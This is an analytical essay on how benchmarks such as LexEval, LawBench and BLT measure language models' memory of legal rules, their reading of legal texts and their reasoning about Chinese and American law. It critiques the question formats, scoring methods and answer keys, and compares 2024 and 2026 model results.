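GPT-5 answered 96.0% of the questions about rules correctly but only 31.3% of those about legal change, the highest legal-change score of any general model in the 2026 results. Larger models don't seem to do much better on legal change. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy on rules rose from 49.1% for the smallest to 99.3% for Qwen3-Max, but on legal change the much smaller Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-Max with a score of 20.7%.

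Some of the gap probably comes from the form of the questions. One sample question has four statements about the history of the age of criminal responsibility. The two correct ones are that the 1979 and 1997 criminal laws had basically the same provisions and that the eleventh amendment lowered the age to 12. If a model has to find both, a lucky guess is much less likely. In the 2024 results, the small model Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B scored 19.7% and beat GPT-4, although it was much weaker on most other tasks. When scores are this low, luck and answering habits may matter as much as knowledge of legal history.

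The questions are also harder in substance, because a model has to recall two versions of a law and compare them to judge whether they are "basically the same". Training data gives little help in distinguishing successive versions, since they share most of their wording and web pages often quote an article without identifying the version. Article numbers can also change between versions. A provision on company takeovers was Article 82 of China's Securities Law in 1998, but the 2005 revision moved it to Article 89 and gave the number 82 to a different provision, so a model trained on pages from both periods will have seen two different texts labelled Article 82.

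Even specialists struggle with this. Xu and colleagues, discussing one error, try to trace an article of the Administrative Litigation Law through its revisions, but they assign both the correct answer and the model's wrong answer to Article 12 of the 2014 version.

Developers may make the problem worse when they select training data. For LegalOne, Li and colleagues kept legal documents from the past five years and prioritised provisions still in force. This suits a model that will mostly answer questions about current law, but it removes much of the evidence of what the law used to be. This selection can't be the main cause of the problem, though, because LegalOne-8B still scored 28.3% on legal change, more than the official Qwen3-8B. Changes to the law after the models' training ended can't fully explain the problem either, because the questions date from 2024 at the latest and GPT-5 came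 out in 2025.

Old law still matters because a court hearing a dispute about a contract from 2014 may have to apply the law as it stood then. A model that reproduces the current article perfectly would give the wrong answer if the article has changed since.

### Does recall matter if a model can look up the law?

Fei and colleagues test models' memory of the law, even though a poor recitation score might not matter much for a model that can look provisions up with a search tool, as lawyers do. Their reasons are that search is unreliable, that a model needs background knowledge to connect what it finds, and that it answers faster from memory.

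Speed is a weak reason for a legal model to memorise the law instead of searching for it. A search adds some delay, but most people who need legal advice would gladly wait a few more seconds for a correct citation. Reasoning models already take time to answer, so the search may be only a small part of the wait. Speed matters more to a company that processes millions of documents, though even there a wrong citation could do more harm than the delay.

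A more serious concern is that search is unreliable. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with search switched on, for Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood on 31 August 2014. The correct article forbids trading securities with misappropriated public funds, but the model returned the old provision on takeovers. Although it identified its source as dating from 1998, it inferred from two other web pages that the text should still be the same in 2014. This is one of only two such failures the paper describes, so it does not show how often search goes wrong.

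Xu and colleagues blame search tools for matching passages by superficial similarity, when finding the right statute can take legal reasoning, and the web for mixing up different versions of the same law. The version problem is fairly simple to fix if a model already knows the name of the law, the date and the article number, because a program can then fetch the exact text from a database organised by version. Xu and colleagues released their collection partly for this purpose. This method doesn't work when a client describes what happened and the model has to work out which law applies. The search engine in the 2019 JEC-QA study often missed passages that the case questions required. Search has improved since then, but this task is still much harder than fetching a known article.

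Models' memory of the law is unreliable too. The best model in CLaw gave the wrong article number about four times in ten. A model can also follow a repealed provision it has memorised instead of the current text in the prompt. Even when a model has the right text, it may not use it well. In LawBench, supplying the relevant article usually didn't improve predictions of prison sentences. Xu and colleagues recommend either further training or better search, but don't argue that models should memorise every statute. They think search remains a practical necessity for now.

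The best argument for memorisation is that a model needs some legal knowledge before it can search. For example, a man who pays a stranger's bill by mistake may be able to get his money back under unjust enrichment, the rule that people must return gains they have no legal basis for keeping. A model that has never come across this rule may not search for it. Even if the model finds the right article, it may fail to connect that article to the rest of the law. This argument supports teaching models concepts and the general layout of the law, but not thousands of articles word for word, so LexEval's questions about concepts are more relevant to it than any recitation score.

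There is some evidence that models with better recall also reason better. Xu and colleagues also had their ten models analyse 254 cases published by China's Supreme People's Court as guidance for other courts, and had another language model grade the answers against the court's reasoning. The grades correlated with accuracy on the numbering task, at 0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs. With only ten models, these correlations are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0 to 0.9. Models that were trained on more Chinese legal text, or are stronger overall, would also tend to do well on both tests even if neither ability helped the other.

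Doubao-1.5-Pro and GPT-4.1 were exceptions. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at naming articles but came only seventh in the case analysis. GPT-4.1 came fourth there, although it was among the weakest at recalling statutes. Good recall was therefore not enough for good analysis, and a model could analyse cases fairly well without it. Li and colleagues suspect that poor memory may be the critical obstacle to more advanced legal tasks, but they also observed that models often reason sensibly when given the relevant provisions. On this evidence, a developer would do better to teach a model legal concepts and leave exact wording, numbers and dates to a good database.

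## Understanding of legal text

At the understanding level, the prompt contains a legal text, and the model has to find something in it, label it or work out what it implies. In principle, this takes little knowledge of the law. In LexEval, Li and colleagues describe this level as understanding and interpreting the facts, entities, concepts and relationships in legal texts, and treat it as groundwork for applying the law. General models do far better here than on memorisation, except on one task, where they have barely improved since 2024.

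### The main tasks

The first five examples below are multiple-choice questions from LexEval. In the last, from Fei and colleagues' LawBench, the model picks the point in dispute from 16 categories.

| Task | Text in the prompt | What the model must find | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element recognition | A defendant admits spending 35,000 yuan on home renovation | The legal element in the sentence | Joint marital property |
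| Fact verification | Evidence about a piece of writing that a college had engraved on a stone | The fact that follows from the evidence | Only the college's internal magazine had published it |
| Reading comprehension | The history of a lawsuit over a decorating job | The kind of payment the first judgment ordered | Payment for work, and interest |
| Relation extraction | Zhao twice invited Ma to a house to take drugs, which Zhao supplied | The legal relation between the two | "Illegal detention" of Ma by Zhao |
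| Named-entity recognition | A theft victim and relatives caught Li at a vegetable market | The people, places and organisations, with their roles | Li is the suspect, Mou the victim, the market the location |
| Point in dispute | A father says his son tricked him into selling a flat, and the son says he signed willingly | The category of the dispute | Whether the contract is valid |

The answer to the relation question looks wrong because Zhao detained nobody. It is probably a mistranslation. Chinese law has a separate offence of providing a place for others to take drugs, which fits these facts.

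### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The percentages below come from the same two rounds of LexEval testing as the memorisation scores. GPT-4's are from 2024, and the rest are from Li and colleagues' 2026 run.

| Model | Elements | Facts | Reading | Relations | Entities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 results) | 79.8 | 51.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 96.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 57.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 97.6 | 84.1 |
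| GPT-5 | 91.6 | 49.7 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.8 | 59.3 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.8 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 98.2 | 88.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 94.0 | 60.3 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 88.3 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 91.8 | 59.3 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 99.8 | 88.8 |

Four of the five tasks have little room left for improvement. The exception is fact verification, where even the best model got about 40% of the questions wrong. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on this task than GPT-4 had two years earlier, but the difference is too small to be meaningful, because with 300 questions each score has a margin of error of nearly six points either way.

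Test format strongly affects these scores. GPT-4 scored 56.5 on reading comprehension and 76.6 on entities in LawBench, against 94.0 and 96.2 in LexEval. In LawBench, models write out their answers and a program counts the words each answer shares with the reference, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks for its extra words. The two benchmarks' questions also come from different rounds of the CAIL competition, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions in LawBench.

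Fei and colleagues removed yes-or-no and unanswerable questions from their reading task, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify questions that a judgment leaves open. The legal model Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.59 on this task, and Fei and colleagues suspect contamination.

GPT-4 did worse on identifying the point in dispute, with an F1 of 41.65 in 2023. This may be partly because the categories overlap. A lawyer could reasonably file a dispute over a car crash under "liability determination", "liability division" or "liability assumption".

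### Why fact verification is harder

Length does not explain the difference. The fact-verification questions average 811 characters and the reading-comprehension questions 780.

The wrong options explain some of the high scores. Li and colleagues drew the wrong options for element recognition at random from labels unrelated to the text, and had ChatGPT write them for the reading, relation and entity tasks. In the entity example, one option classifies the vegetable market as stolen currency and another gives the police as the value of an item, so a model can reject both without reading the passage. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 88.0% on reading comprehension in the 2026 results, but only 34.7% on fact verification, for which legal experts wrote the wrong options.

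The experts' options are hard to reject because they are plausible. In the example, the author of the piece sued the college for using it without his name. He submitted an issue of the magazine, photographs of the stone and a notary's certificate, and the college replied that the magazine was for internal study only. In the wrong options, the author agreed to have his signature removed, wrote the piece in his breaks as his own work, or saw the college reprint it in a book for profit. Any of these could be true in a copyright dispute, but nothing in the passage supports them. Besides finding statements that are in the passage, as in reading comprehension, the model has to detect when a statement has no support there.

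With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 79.8% to 96.8% for labelling elements and from 78.0% to 97.4% for labelling relations, but only from 51.0% to 52.3% for fact verification. GPT-4 could apparently read the texts in the labelling tasks well enough without examples and lacked only the labelling conventions, which an example can show. Fact verification requires judging what the evidence in a case proves, and an example from another case does little to help with that.

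Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. The "correct" option in the copyright example also states that the piece had limited influence. The passage never mentions its influence, and the claim that only an internal magazine had published it is the college's argument, which the court had not yet accepted. A careful lawyer might reject all four options. If many questions are like this one, a score of 60% could be close to the best a sensible reader would get. Giving the same questions to lawyers would show how much of the difficulty comes from flawed questions.

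### Does extracting a name show an understanding of law?

Tests of how well models understand legal text mostly test reading rather than legal knowledge. In LawBench's entity-recognition example, the police return seized mobile phones to the victims, Yan and Xiao, and the model must list the victims, the stolen items and the organisation. Anyone who can read Chinese could do this. The task is still useful, since a court with thousands of judgments to index would like a program to do it.

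LawBench's question about who borrowed the money in a loan case is a little closer to law, because the model has to tell the borrowers, Li2 and Si x1, from a guarantor, Li x3. A model can get full marks without noticing two other points that a lawyer would notice in the same judgment. Li x3 guaranteed only the second loan, so she may owe nothing on the first. Li2 and Si x1 signed as each other's spouses but never registered a marriage, which could matter if the lender tried to hold one of them liable as the other's spouse.

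Element recognition has the opposite problem, because the answer is not entirely in the text. The sentence about home renovation doesn't mention a marriage. To choose "joint marital property", a model has to know that spending on a home matters when a couple divides its assets, or eliminate the other options. So the understanding level includes some tasks that depend on remembering the law, along with some that need no legal knowledge.

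### Finding a line or a subsection

Lawyers also need the more basic skill of finding the exact place in a document. In American litigation, witnesses answer questions under oath before trial, and a court reporter types up a transcript with numbered lines, called a deposition. A lawyer who relies on it must cite the page and line. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested whether models could look up such references in depositions, American federal statutes and invented statutes made of nonsense words. They expected a person with no specialist knowledge to score close to 100%.

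Models of the time could not reliably quote or locate lines of legal text. The 2023 version of *BLT* reports that GPT-4 failed 23% of the time when asked to quote a given line from a single page of 15 lines. The later version reports a 13% failure rate for GPT-4o. When GPT-4 was given a quotation and asked for its line number, it usually missed by one line. In one invented statute, subsection (b) defined "baitisolist" and subsection (c) defined "roussiont", but GPT-4 cited (b) for "roussiont".

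Longer prompts made the errors much more common. Across all eleven tests, GPT-4o averaged 94.4% on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens but 50.1% on prompts of up to 128,000. At the longer length (120 or 140 pages of deposition), it quoted the requested line only 10% of the time.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models would quote the legal text they were given or the version they had memorised. They made a small change to a real provision, such as turning "shall" into "may", and asked the model to quote the changed version. In 1,000 trials, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. The error is rare but dangerous, because a lawyer who pasted in a newly amended statute could get the old law back and might not notice.

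A small amount of fine-tuning fixed most of these failures. After training on 9,900 examples, the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored at least 98% on every test with short prompts. Its correct answers on a set of 276 tax-law cases also rose from 150 to 168. The model could evidently learn to follow a reference, but its original training had not taught it to do so reliably.

These results are dated, since the newest models in the paper are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both may also have been trained on test questions found online. More recent evidence is less direct. The model evaluation company Vals AI ran a legal test in which some questions had to be answered using only excerpts from the supplied documents. GPT-5.1 was the most accurate model, but many others did poorly at nuanced interpretation. That test doesn't show whether a model can find line 7 of a deposition. Running the BLT code on the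 models of 2026 would be an inexpensive way to find out, with little risk of contamination because the code can generate unlimited new questions.

### Interpretation in the lawyer's sense

In LegalBench, "interpretation" usually means classifying a piece of legal text, such as a contract clause on audit rights. The benchmark also includes SARA, the source of the tax-law cases above. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe SARA as nine sections of the federal tax code combined with 376 invented cases, each with an unambiguous answer. A model can get these cases wrong by looking up the wrong provision. The early model GPT-3 was asked whether Alice's relationship to Bob fell under section 152(d)(2)(C), which covers parents and their ancestors. It analysed (D), which covers step-parents, and got the answer wrong.

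General models now do well on LegalBench as a whole. GPT-5 led 62 other models with 84.6% when it came out in 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5*. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, which includes models from 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%, and the top ten are within 1.6 points. These overall scores also cover recall and issue-spotting, but most of the tasks test interpretation, so a model that was bad at interpretation could hardly score this high.

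Lawyers often use "interpretation" to mean choosing between readings of a text when competent people disagree. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, an American federal statute, limits the government's power to burden "a person's exercise of religion" but does not define "person". In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a chain of craft shops counted as one. A different statute, the Dictionary Act, defines "person" to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. The majority held that the 1993 Act protected closely held companies such as Hobby Lobby. Two of the dissenting justices thought the context excluded businesses run for profit.

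A model given only the 1993 Act could quote the phrase and classify the provision correctly, but it could not find the definition there. It would have to remember the Dictionary Act, search for it, or say that something was missing. The BLT tests avoid this difficulty by always including the definition in the prompt. A model that found the Dictionary Act would still have to argue about context, on which the justices disagreed. A benchmark can easily check whether a model found the right definition, but grading the argument about context is much harder, and LegalBench leaves such disputes out.

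Even where the law is not in dispute, models can answer poorly when given the right text. On the Thai questions in *NitiBench+*, none of 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored above 5.8 out of 10 with the correct sections in the prompt, and the weakest scored 2.0. Their main difficulty was applying the law to the facts.

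## Logical inference from rules and facts

The Thai results suggest that a model can reach the wrong conclusion even when it has the right law. Benchmarks test this final step, applying a rule to facts to reach a result, at the logical inference level. General models' scores at this level have risen a good deal since 2024, but unevenly, and several of the tasks need very little logic.

### From a stolen bike to a sentence

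The legal syllogism has two premises, a rule and the facts. If both are true, the conclusion must be true, so a reasoner who reaches a wrong conclusion had the wrong rule or the wrong facts, or failed to see that the facts fit the rule. Lawyers spend most of their effort deciding whether the facts fit the rule, because statutes describe particular events in general words.

One of the theft cases in LexEval, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, shows the steps. On the evening of 11 February 2015, a man named Zhang took an unlocked electric bike from outside a supermarket and kept it for himself. A price bureau valued it at 2,800 yuan. A Chinese court would proceed roughly as follows:

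1. **Article.** Article 264 of the Criminal Law covers stealing property of a "relatively large" value.
2. **Charge.** Zhang secretly took something that belonged to someone else and meant to keep it, so the charge is theft.
3. **Amount.** Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, "relatively large" starts somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan, and each province sets its own threshold. In most places 2,800 yuan is enough.
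4. **Sentence.** For this amount, Article 264 allows up to three years in prison, or a lighter penalty such as a fine. The court chooses within that range.

Each step has a counterpart in the two main Chinese benchmarks:

| Step | Result for Zhang | LawBench task | LexEval task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Article 264 | Fact-based article prediction | Article prediction |
| Charge | Theft | Charge prediction | Cause prediction |
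| Amount | 2,800 yuan | Criminal damages calculation | Legal calculation (the nearest match) |
| Sentence | Up to three years | Prison term prediction | Penalty prediction |

A finding of guilt takes more than one syllogism. In a theory of crime that many Chinese lawyers use, the court asks whether the act fits the definition of the offence, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, and finally whether the defendant was responsible for it, which a young child or a severely ill person might not be. Li and colleagues give an example in which their model LegalOne-8B applies this theory to a couple who recruited players for a gambling website. The answer refers to all three stages, but its headings are "objective elements", "subjective elements" and "culpability", with none for justification. The omission hardly matters in this case because self-defence is not a plausible justification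 for running a gambling site, but in a case about a fight it could lead to the conviction of someone who acted in self-defence.

A benchmark that checks only the verdict would miss such a gap. Some newer tests grade the steps separately. PLawBench, a Chinese set of 280 questions, has separate scores for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and law, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

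### Multi-hop reasoning, calculation and argument mining

The other inference tasks in LexEval go beyond the routine criminal case. "Multi-hop" questions, which Li and colleagues took from the national legal qualification exam, require several inferences in a row. In one, a hotel guest tries to leave for the station without paying. An attendant holds him back and calls the police, and the guest threatens to sue over his loss of freedom and missed train. The model must decide how the law classifies the hotel's conduct.

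The right answer is self-help. To reach it, a model has to take into account that holding someone back would normally violate his freedom, that the hotel has a claim to its money, that the claim may become worthless once he boards a train, and that the law lets people protect such a claim by reasonable means if they turn to the authorities at once. One wrong option, "right to defense", sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know the legal categories. Because the question doesn't explain self-help, it tests recall as well as reasoning.

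Calculation questions can be purer tests of inference. One states that a temporary bank account may last at most two years and that a company founded in 2015 opened one on 1 January 2017, then asks when the account expires. The rule is in the question, the founding date is a distraction, and the answer is 1 January 2019. The calculation questions in LawBench instead ask how much money a crime involved. For a burglar with five victims, the model has to add up the losses and leave out irrelevant figures. Fei and colleagues count a reply as correct if any number in it matches the answer, because models tend to write out the whole calculation. A model that reaches the right total but then gives a wrong final answer would still be marked correct.

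In argument mining, a model matches a plaintiff's claim with the defence statement that answers it. In LexEval's example, the plaintiff claims 250,894 yuan for a badly injured forearm. The correct option is the defendant's statement that the arm has healed, so he owes nothing. Another option is his statement that he struck the plaintiff only because the plaintiff had insulted him. A lawyer might well use that statement against the claim too, since provocation by the victim can reduce compensation. If many questions have a second defensible answer like this, even an excellent lawyer would score well below 100%.

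### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LexEval's six inference tasks. GPT-4's results are from the original 2024 test, and the others are from the 2026 run in the LegalOne paper by Li and colleagues.

| Task | GPT-4 (2024 results) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Best general model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge (cause of action) | 80.3 | 81.1 | 71.6 | DeepSeek-R1, 83.1 |
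| Article | 68.3 | 93.4 | 89.4 | Kimi-K2-thinking, 97.6 |
| Penalty | 53.7 | 58.2 | 70.3 | Qwen3-Max, 72.8 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 33.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | Kimi-K2-thinking, 59.6 |
| Calculation | 66.0 | 62.5 | 92.25 | GPT-5, 92.25 |
| Argument mining | 57.8 | 64.0 | 63.8 | Kimi-K2-thinking, 69.0 |

GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by at least 16 points on four of the six tasks. The gain on argument mining was only six points, which is close to what chance could produce with 500 questions. On charges, GPT-5 did nearly nine points worse. With 1,000 questions, that drop is too large to be luck, but the two runs used different software and settings, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 itself is worse at the task.

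Much of the improvement on calculation and multi-hop questions probably comes from letting the model work the problem out before answering. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, did about as well as GPT-4 on these tasks, while models that reason first did far better. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model that reasons in steps, scored 72.0 on calculation, ahead of GPT-4o. The sample prompts from 2024 told models to answer without an explanation, which severely handicaps them in arithmetic.

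Article prediction most likely improved because the training data included more Chinese law. That is also the most likely reason the small Chinese model Qwen-14B-Chat scored 91.0 on this task in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 68.3. Step-by-step reasoning can't be the main cause of the improvement, because GPT-4o had already scored 93.4, slightly more than GPT-5. Contamination may also have helped the newer models.

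Adding three worked examples to the prompt made little difference to most of GPT-4's inference scores. Its multi-hop score fell from 33.2 to 27.2, but none of the others moved by more than about two points. Qwen-14B-Chat's scores changed much more, with its penalty score rising from 27.9 to 61.2 and its charge score falling from 80.2 to 58.6. Three examples can't have taught the model how to determine penalties and made it forget how to determine charges, so changes this large probably reflect how it chose among the options.

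### Which tasks test logic?

Charge prediction is probably the weakest test of logic among the six. In LexEval's sample question, the police catch a man trying to steal an electric tricycle while carrying a bone-cutting knife that counts as a weapon. The model only has to match the word "steal" with "theft", because Li and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from other charges, such as assembling a crowd to cause a disturbance. It doesn't have to work out whether the theft was complete or what difference the knife makes, as a lawyer would.

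A model can do well on this task largely by matching patterns, as the early neural model's results on CAIL showed for the common charges. In LexEval, Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8, six points more than GPT-5. If the task required much legal reasoning, such a small model would probably not beat one of the strongest models of its time.

The scores may have stalled at around 80 because of how the questions are written. One of the wrong options in Chen's case is "property infringement crime". In translation at least, this seems to name the chapter of the Criminal Law that contains theft, so a model could reasonably select both this and theft, and lose the point. LawBench's version is easier in another way, since a model that associates Article 264 with theft can name the charge from the article number in the prompt, without using the facts.

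Article prediction requires a model to recognise the crime and remember the number of the article that covers it. The sample question in LexEval describes a man who sold 0.7 grams of methamphetamine for 300 yuan. The options are Articles 418, 347, 490 and 252. The printed answer, 490, must be a mistake, because the Criminal Law has only 452 articles and the one on drug dealing is 347. The best models score over 97% on this task, so such errors can't be common in the actual test.

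To predict articles, a model has to remember which crime goes with which article number, which evidently doesn't require knowing the wording. Fei and colleagues expected models with a poor memory of the law to predict articles badly, yet InternLM2-20B scored only 11.95 on reciting articles and 69.98 on predicting them. Wisdom-Interrogatory, the best at reciting, scored 32.84. GPT-4 usually found the right article for common crimes such as theft and robbery but struggled with rarer ones such as illegal logging, which looks like a gap in knowledge rather than in logic.

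Sentencing is different because logic doesn't determine the exact sentence. Under Article 264, Zhang can get up to three years. Whether he gets six months or ten months depends on his record, his confession, the return of the bike and the judge's own view. A model that predicts ten months when the court chose six has made no logical mistake, but predicting five years would be one, because the article doesn't allow that for a theft of this amount.

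LexEval's penalty options make the results harder to interpret. As printed, they are 0–10 years, 10–25 years, 25–80 years, life imprisonment and death. But Chinese law caps a fixed prison term at 15 years for a single crime and 25 for several, so nobody could fall in the third band. Few ordinary thefts or assaults lead to more than ten years, so a model could get nearly full marks by always choosing the first band. Yet no model scored above 72.8%. "Years" is probably a mistranslation of "months". In that case the question does test prediction, but a model still loses the point if it predicts nine months and the judge imposes eleven.

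I think the calculation and multi-hop scores are the strongest evidence of inference, because a model usually can't answer these questions by matching a word in the facts to a word in the options. Calculation is the cleaner test when the question states the rule. Multi-hop questions are closer to what lawyers do, but a model may get one wrong because it doesn't know a doctrine rather than because it reasoned badly.

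Another way to find out whether a model reasons is to change the facts and see whether its answer changes as it should. In *LJPCheck*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues borrowed functional tests from software engineering, where each test checks one specific behaviour. They argue that a model that predicts judgments can score well on public datasets without being tested for important qualities such as fairness. In the bike example, the charge against Zhang should stay the same if the bike is a different colour, but should become robbery if he knocked the owner down to get it.

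### How generous is the prison-term score?

LawBench asks for a number of months instead of a band and gives partial credit for a near miss. Fei and colleagues describe the score in words: take the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and the actual term, then rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Read literally, this would put GPT-4's typical error at about a month and a half, which isn't believable for a model guessing at sentences. The published scores fit much better if the formula compares the logarithms of the two terms. If *p* is the predicted term in months, *t* is the actual term, and the scale ends at 216 months (18 years), such a score is:

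score = 100 × (1 − |ln(*p* + 1) − ln(*t* + 1)| ÷ ln 216)

Suppose the court sentenced Zhang to 12 months. If a model predicts 24 months, double the actual sentence, the difference between ln 25 and ln 13 is 0.654. Dividing by ln 216 (5.375) gives 0.122, so the model scores 87.8. If another model predicts 36 months, the most that the law allows, the difference is 1.046 and the score is still 80.5. A somewhat different upper end of the scale would change these scores only slightly.

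A logarithmic score measures errors in proportion, which is sensible because an error of six months matters more when the true term is three months than when it is ten years. But this version is so lenient that a program could score well without reading the case. If it always answered "12 months", it would score 78.1 when the true term was 3 months, 88.5 for 6 months, 100 for 12 and 80.5 for 36. Its average over an equal mix of those four terms would be 86.8.

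GPT-4 scored 82.62 on this task when given the article's number but not its text. By the formula above, that is like predicting 32 months for a 12-month sentence. The other seven models in Fei and colleagues' detailed results scored between 76 and 82. One of them, LexiLaw, scored 78.08 here but averaged only 28.78 over the whole benchmark. Because such different models do almost equally well on this task, it reveals little about any of them.

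Other researchers have handled prison terms differently. When the Stanford AIMS Lab republished LawBench in a version that marks each answer right or wrong, it left out the prison-term tasks because LawBench defines no threshold for counting a predicted term as correct. When training LegalOne, Li and colleagues rewarded a predicted term only if it was within 10% of the court's. For a 12-month sentence, that means 11, 12 or 13 months, so the prediction of 24 months would have received no reward. This may be too strict for a decision that involves discretion. I would prefer two scores, one for staying within the range the law allows and another for closeness to the court's choice.

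### Does the text of the law help?

Fei and colleagues ran the prison-term task with and without the text of the legal article, to imitate a system that looks up the law and gives it to the model. The scores below are from the 2024 version of their paper, for models that were given no worked examples.

| Model | Without the text | With the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.62 | 81.91 | −0.71 |
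| InternLM2-20B | 81.81 | 83.19 | +1.38 |
| InternLM2-7B | 81.42 | 80.11 | −1.31 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 81.32 | 79.95 | −1.37 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 80.36 | 81.10 | +0.74 |
| LexiLaw | 78.08 | 74.92 | −3.16 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.23 | 75.52 | −1.71 |
| StableBeluga2 | 76.06 | 65.35 | −10.71 |

Six of the eight models did worse with the article's text. With one worked example in the prompt, the text helped four of the eight, by less than half a point each. Fei and colleagues conclude that most models can't make good use of an article's content and that simply retrieving the law may not improve their predictions.

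I think the experiment is too weak to support this reading of the results, though the reading is reasonable. From the text of Article 264, a model could learn that Zhang can get up to three years, but not where in that range the judge will set the sentence, which is what the task scores. Even a model that understood statutes perfectly might gain very little from the text, and the forgiving metric would shrink any gain further.

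The set-up may also have hidden some of the benefit. The researchers added the article at the end of the question, and their software cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, so in a long case the model could have lost part of the article. A program then picked out the predicted term by looking for numbers followed by "month" or "year". If a model quoted "not more than three years" from the article before giving its own answer, the program might have scored the quotation instead. Either problem could have contributed to StableBeluga2's fall of nearly 11 points, though confirming this would require checking its replies.

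A better experiment would use questions that the article's text settles, such as whether a theft of 2,800 yuan can lead to five years in prison. A model would always answer these correctly if it read the article properly, but could only guess if it had forgotten the text.

### Separating inference from recall

A test of inference alone must give every model the rule and ensure that no model has an advantage from having been trained on it. Putting the rule in the prompt meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because strong models have been trained on most published law.

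LegalBench supplies the rule in its rule-conclusion and rule-application tasks. Some of them concern diversity jurisdiction, which under American law requires that no plaintiff come from the same state as any defendant and that more than $75,000 be at stake. Suppose Ana from Ohio sues Ben from Texas and Carl from Ohio for $90,000. The federal court has no diversity jurisdiction, because Ana and Carl are both from Ohio. In a conclusion task, the model only has to answer "no", and random guessing would be right half the time. In an application task, the model must also explain its answer, so a model that said "no" but gave the amount of money as the reason would fail on the explanation.

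Diversity jurisdiction is a limited test of inference because American civil procedure textbooks routinely cover it. A model may have seen hundreds of worked examples, so it might reach a correct answer more through familiarity than by applying the rule in the prompt. The SARA tax cases have the same weakness, because their rules come from the real tax code.

Results on SARA show how easily other failures can be mistaken for bad reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo improved on these cases after training that taught it only to find lines and subsections in a text, so some of its earlier mistakes must have come from applying the wrong subsection or failing to find one. It still got only 61% of the yes-or-no cases right, compared with about 50% for random guessing, so finding the right provision was only part of the problem.

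Invented statutes remove the advantage of familiarity. A tester could write, "A blick that morps a trin owes two dax, unless the trin was fendled." If Zop is a blick and morped a trin that nobody had fendled, Zop owes two dax. No model can have memorised this law, and the words have no associations to help it guess. The tester can then add exceptions, definitions and cross-references one at a time to find the point at which the model fails. GPT-4's wrong citation in the nonsense statute from BLT was a failure to locate the rule, a step that comes before any inference.

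The drawback is that nonsense words remove most of what makes legal reasoning difficult. A model does not have to decide whether an e-scooter is a "vehicle" if the rule is only about blicks. A high score would show that a model can follow the structure of a rule, but not that it can decide whether messy facts fall under ordinary words.

A tester can alter a real provision while keeping its ordinary vocabulary, then ask the model to apply the new version. In Zhang's case, the prompt might say that the maximum sentence for a theft of this size is now six months. A model that reasons from the prompt will stay within that limit, but one that relies on memory may say a year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues used altered provisions only to test how well models quote them. Applying an altered rule could be harder than quoting it, because the old rule can affect the model's reasoning even when it copies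 the new one correctly.

The results from 2026 suggest that models now reliably apply a supplied rule in some settings but do so poorly in others. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered about 92% of LexEval's calculation questions correctly, and at least some of those questions state the rule. In the Thai test, open-weight models did poorly even with the correct sections in the prompt. The tests differ in language, models and grading, so the gap has no single explanation. But a rule such as a two-year limit on a bank account needs no interpretation, whereas the Thai questions required models to work out how the sections applied to a set of facts.

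## What a score at each level does and does not measure

GPT-4 averaged 27.8% on LexEval's memorisation tasks in 2024 and 79.8% on its understanding tasks. Li and colleagues inferred from results like these that language models have a poor memory for law. They may well be right, but a model can lose points on a memorisation task even if it has learned the relevant law, and it can answer reasoning questions correctly without reasoning. Scores depend heavily on the form of the questions, how a program reads the answers, and what was in the model's training data.

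### Several correct options and no partial credit

The published examples of LexEval's multiple-choice tasks have four options, or five for penalties, and some have more than one correct option. As in JEC-QA, a model earns the point only if it picks exactly the right set. With four options and any combination possibly correct, a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time.

This rule can make a model look more ignorant than it is. Suppose a model judges each of four statements separately and is right about each with probability *p*. It then gets the whole question right with probability *p*⁴:

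| Statements judged correctly | Questions answered correctly | Comparable score on legal change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 6% | |
| 61% | 14% | GPT-4 in 2024 (14.0%) |
| 75% | 32% | GPT-5 in 2026 (31.3%) |
| 90% | 66% | |

This calculation is a simplification, because statements about the same law are not independent and some questions have a single answer. But it suggests that GPT-5 knows considerably more legal history than its 31% score indicates. GPT-4's score of 14% looks bad even when adjusted to 61%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

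The score expected from guessing also varies between tasks at the same level. On LexEval's questions about legal rules, 20 of the 38 models scored between 23% and 28%, roughly what guessing would produce if most questions had one correct option. A score of 25% on rules may therefore reflect less knowledge than a score of 14% on legal change.

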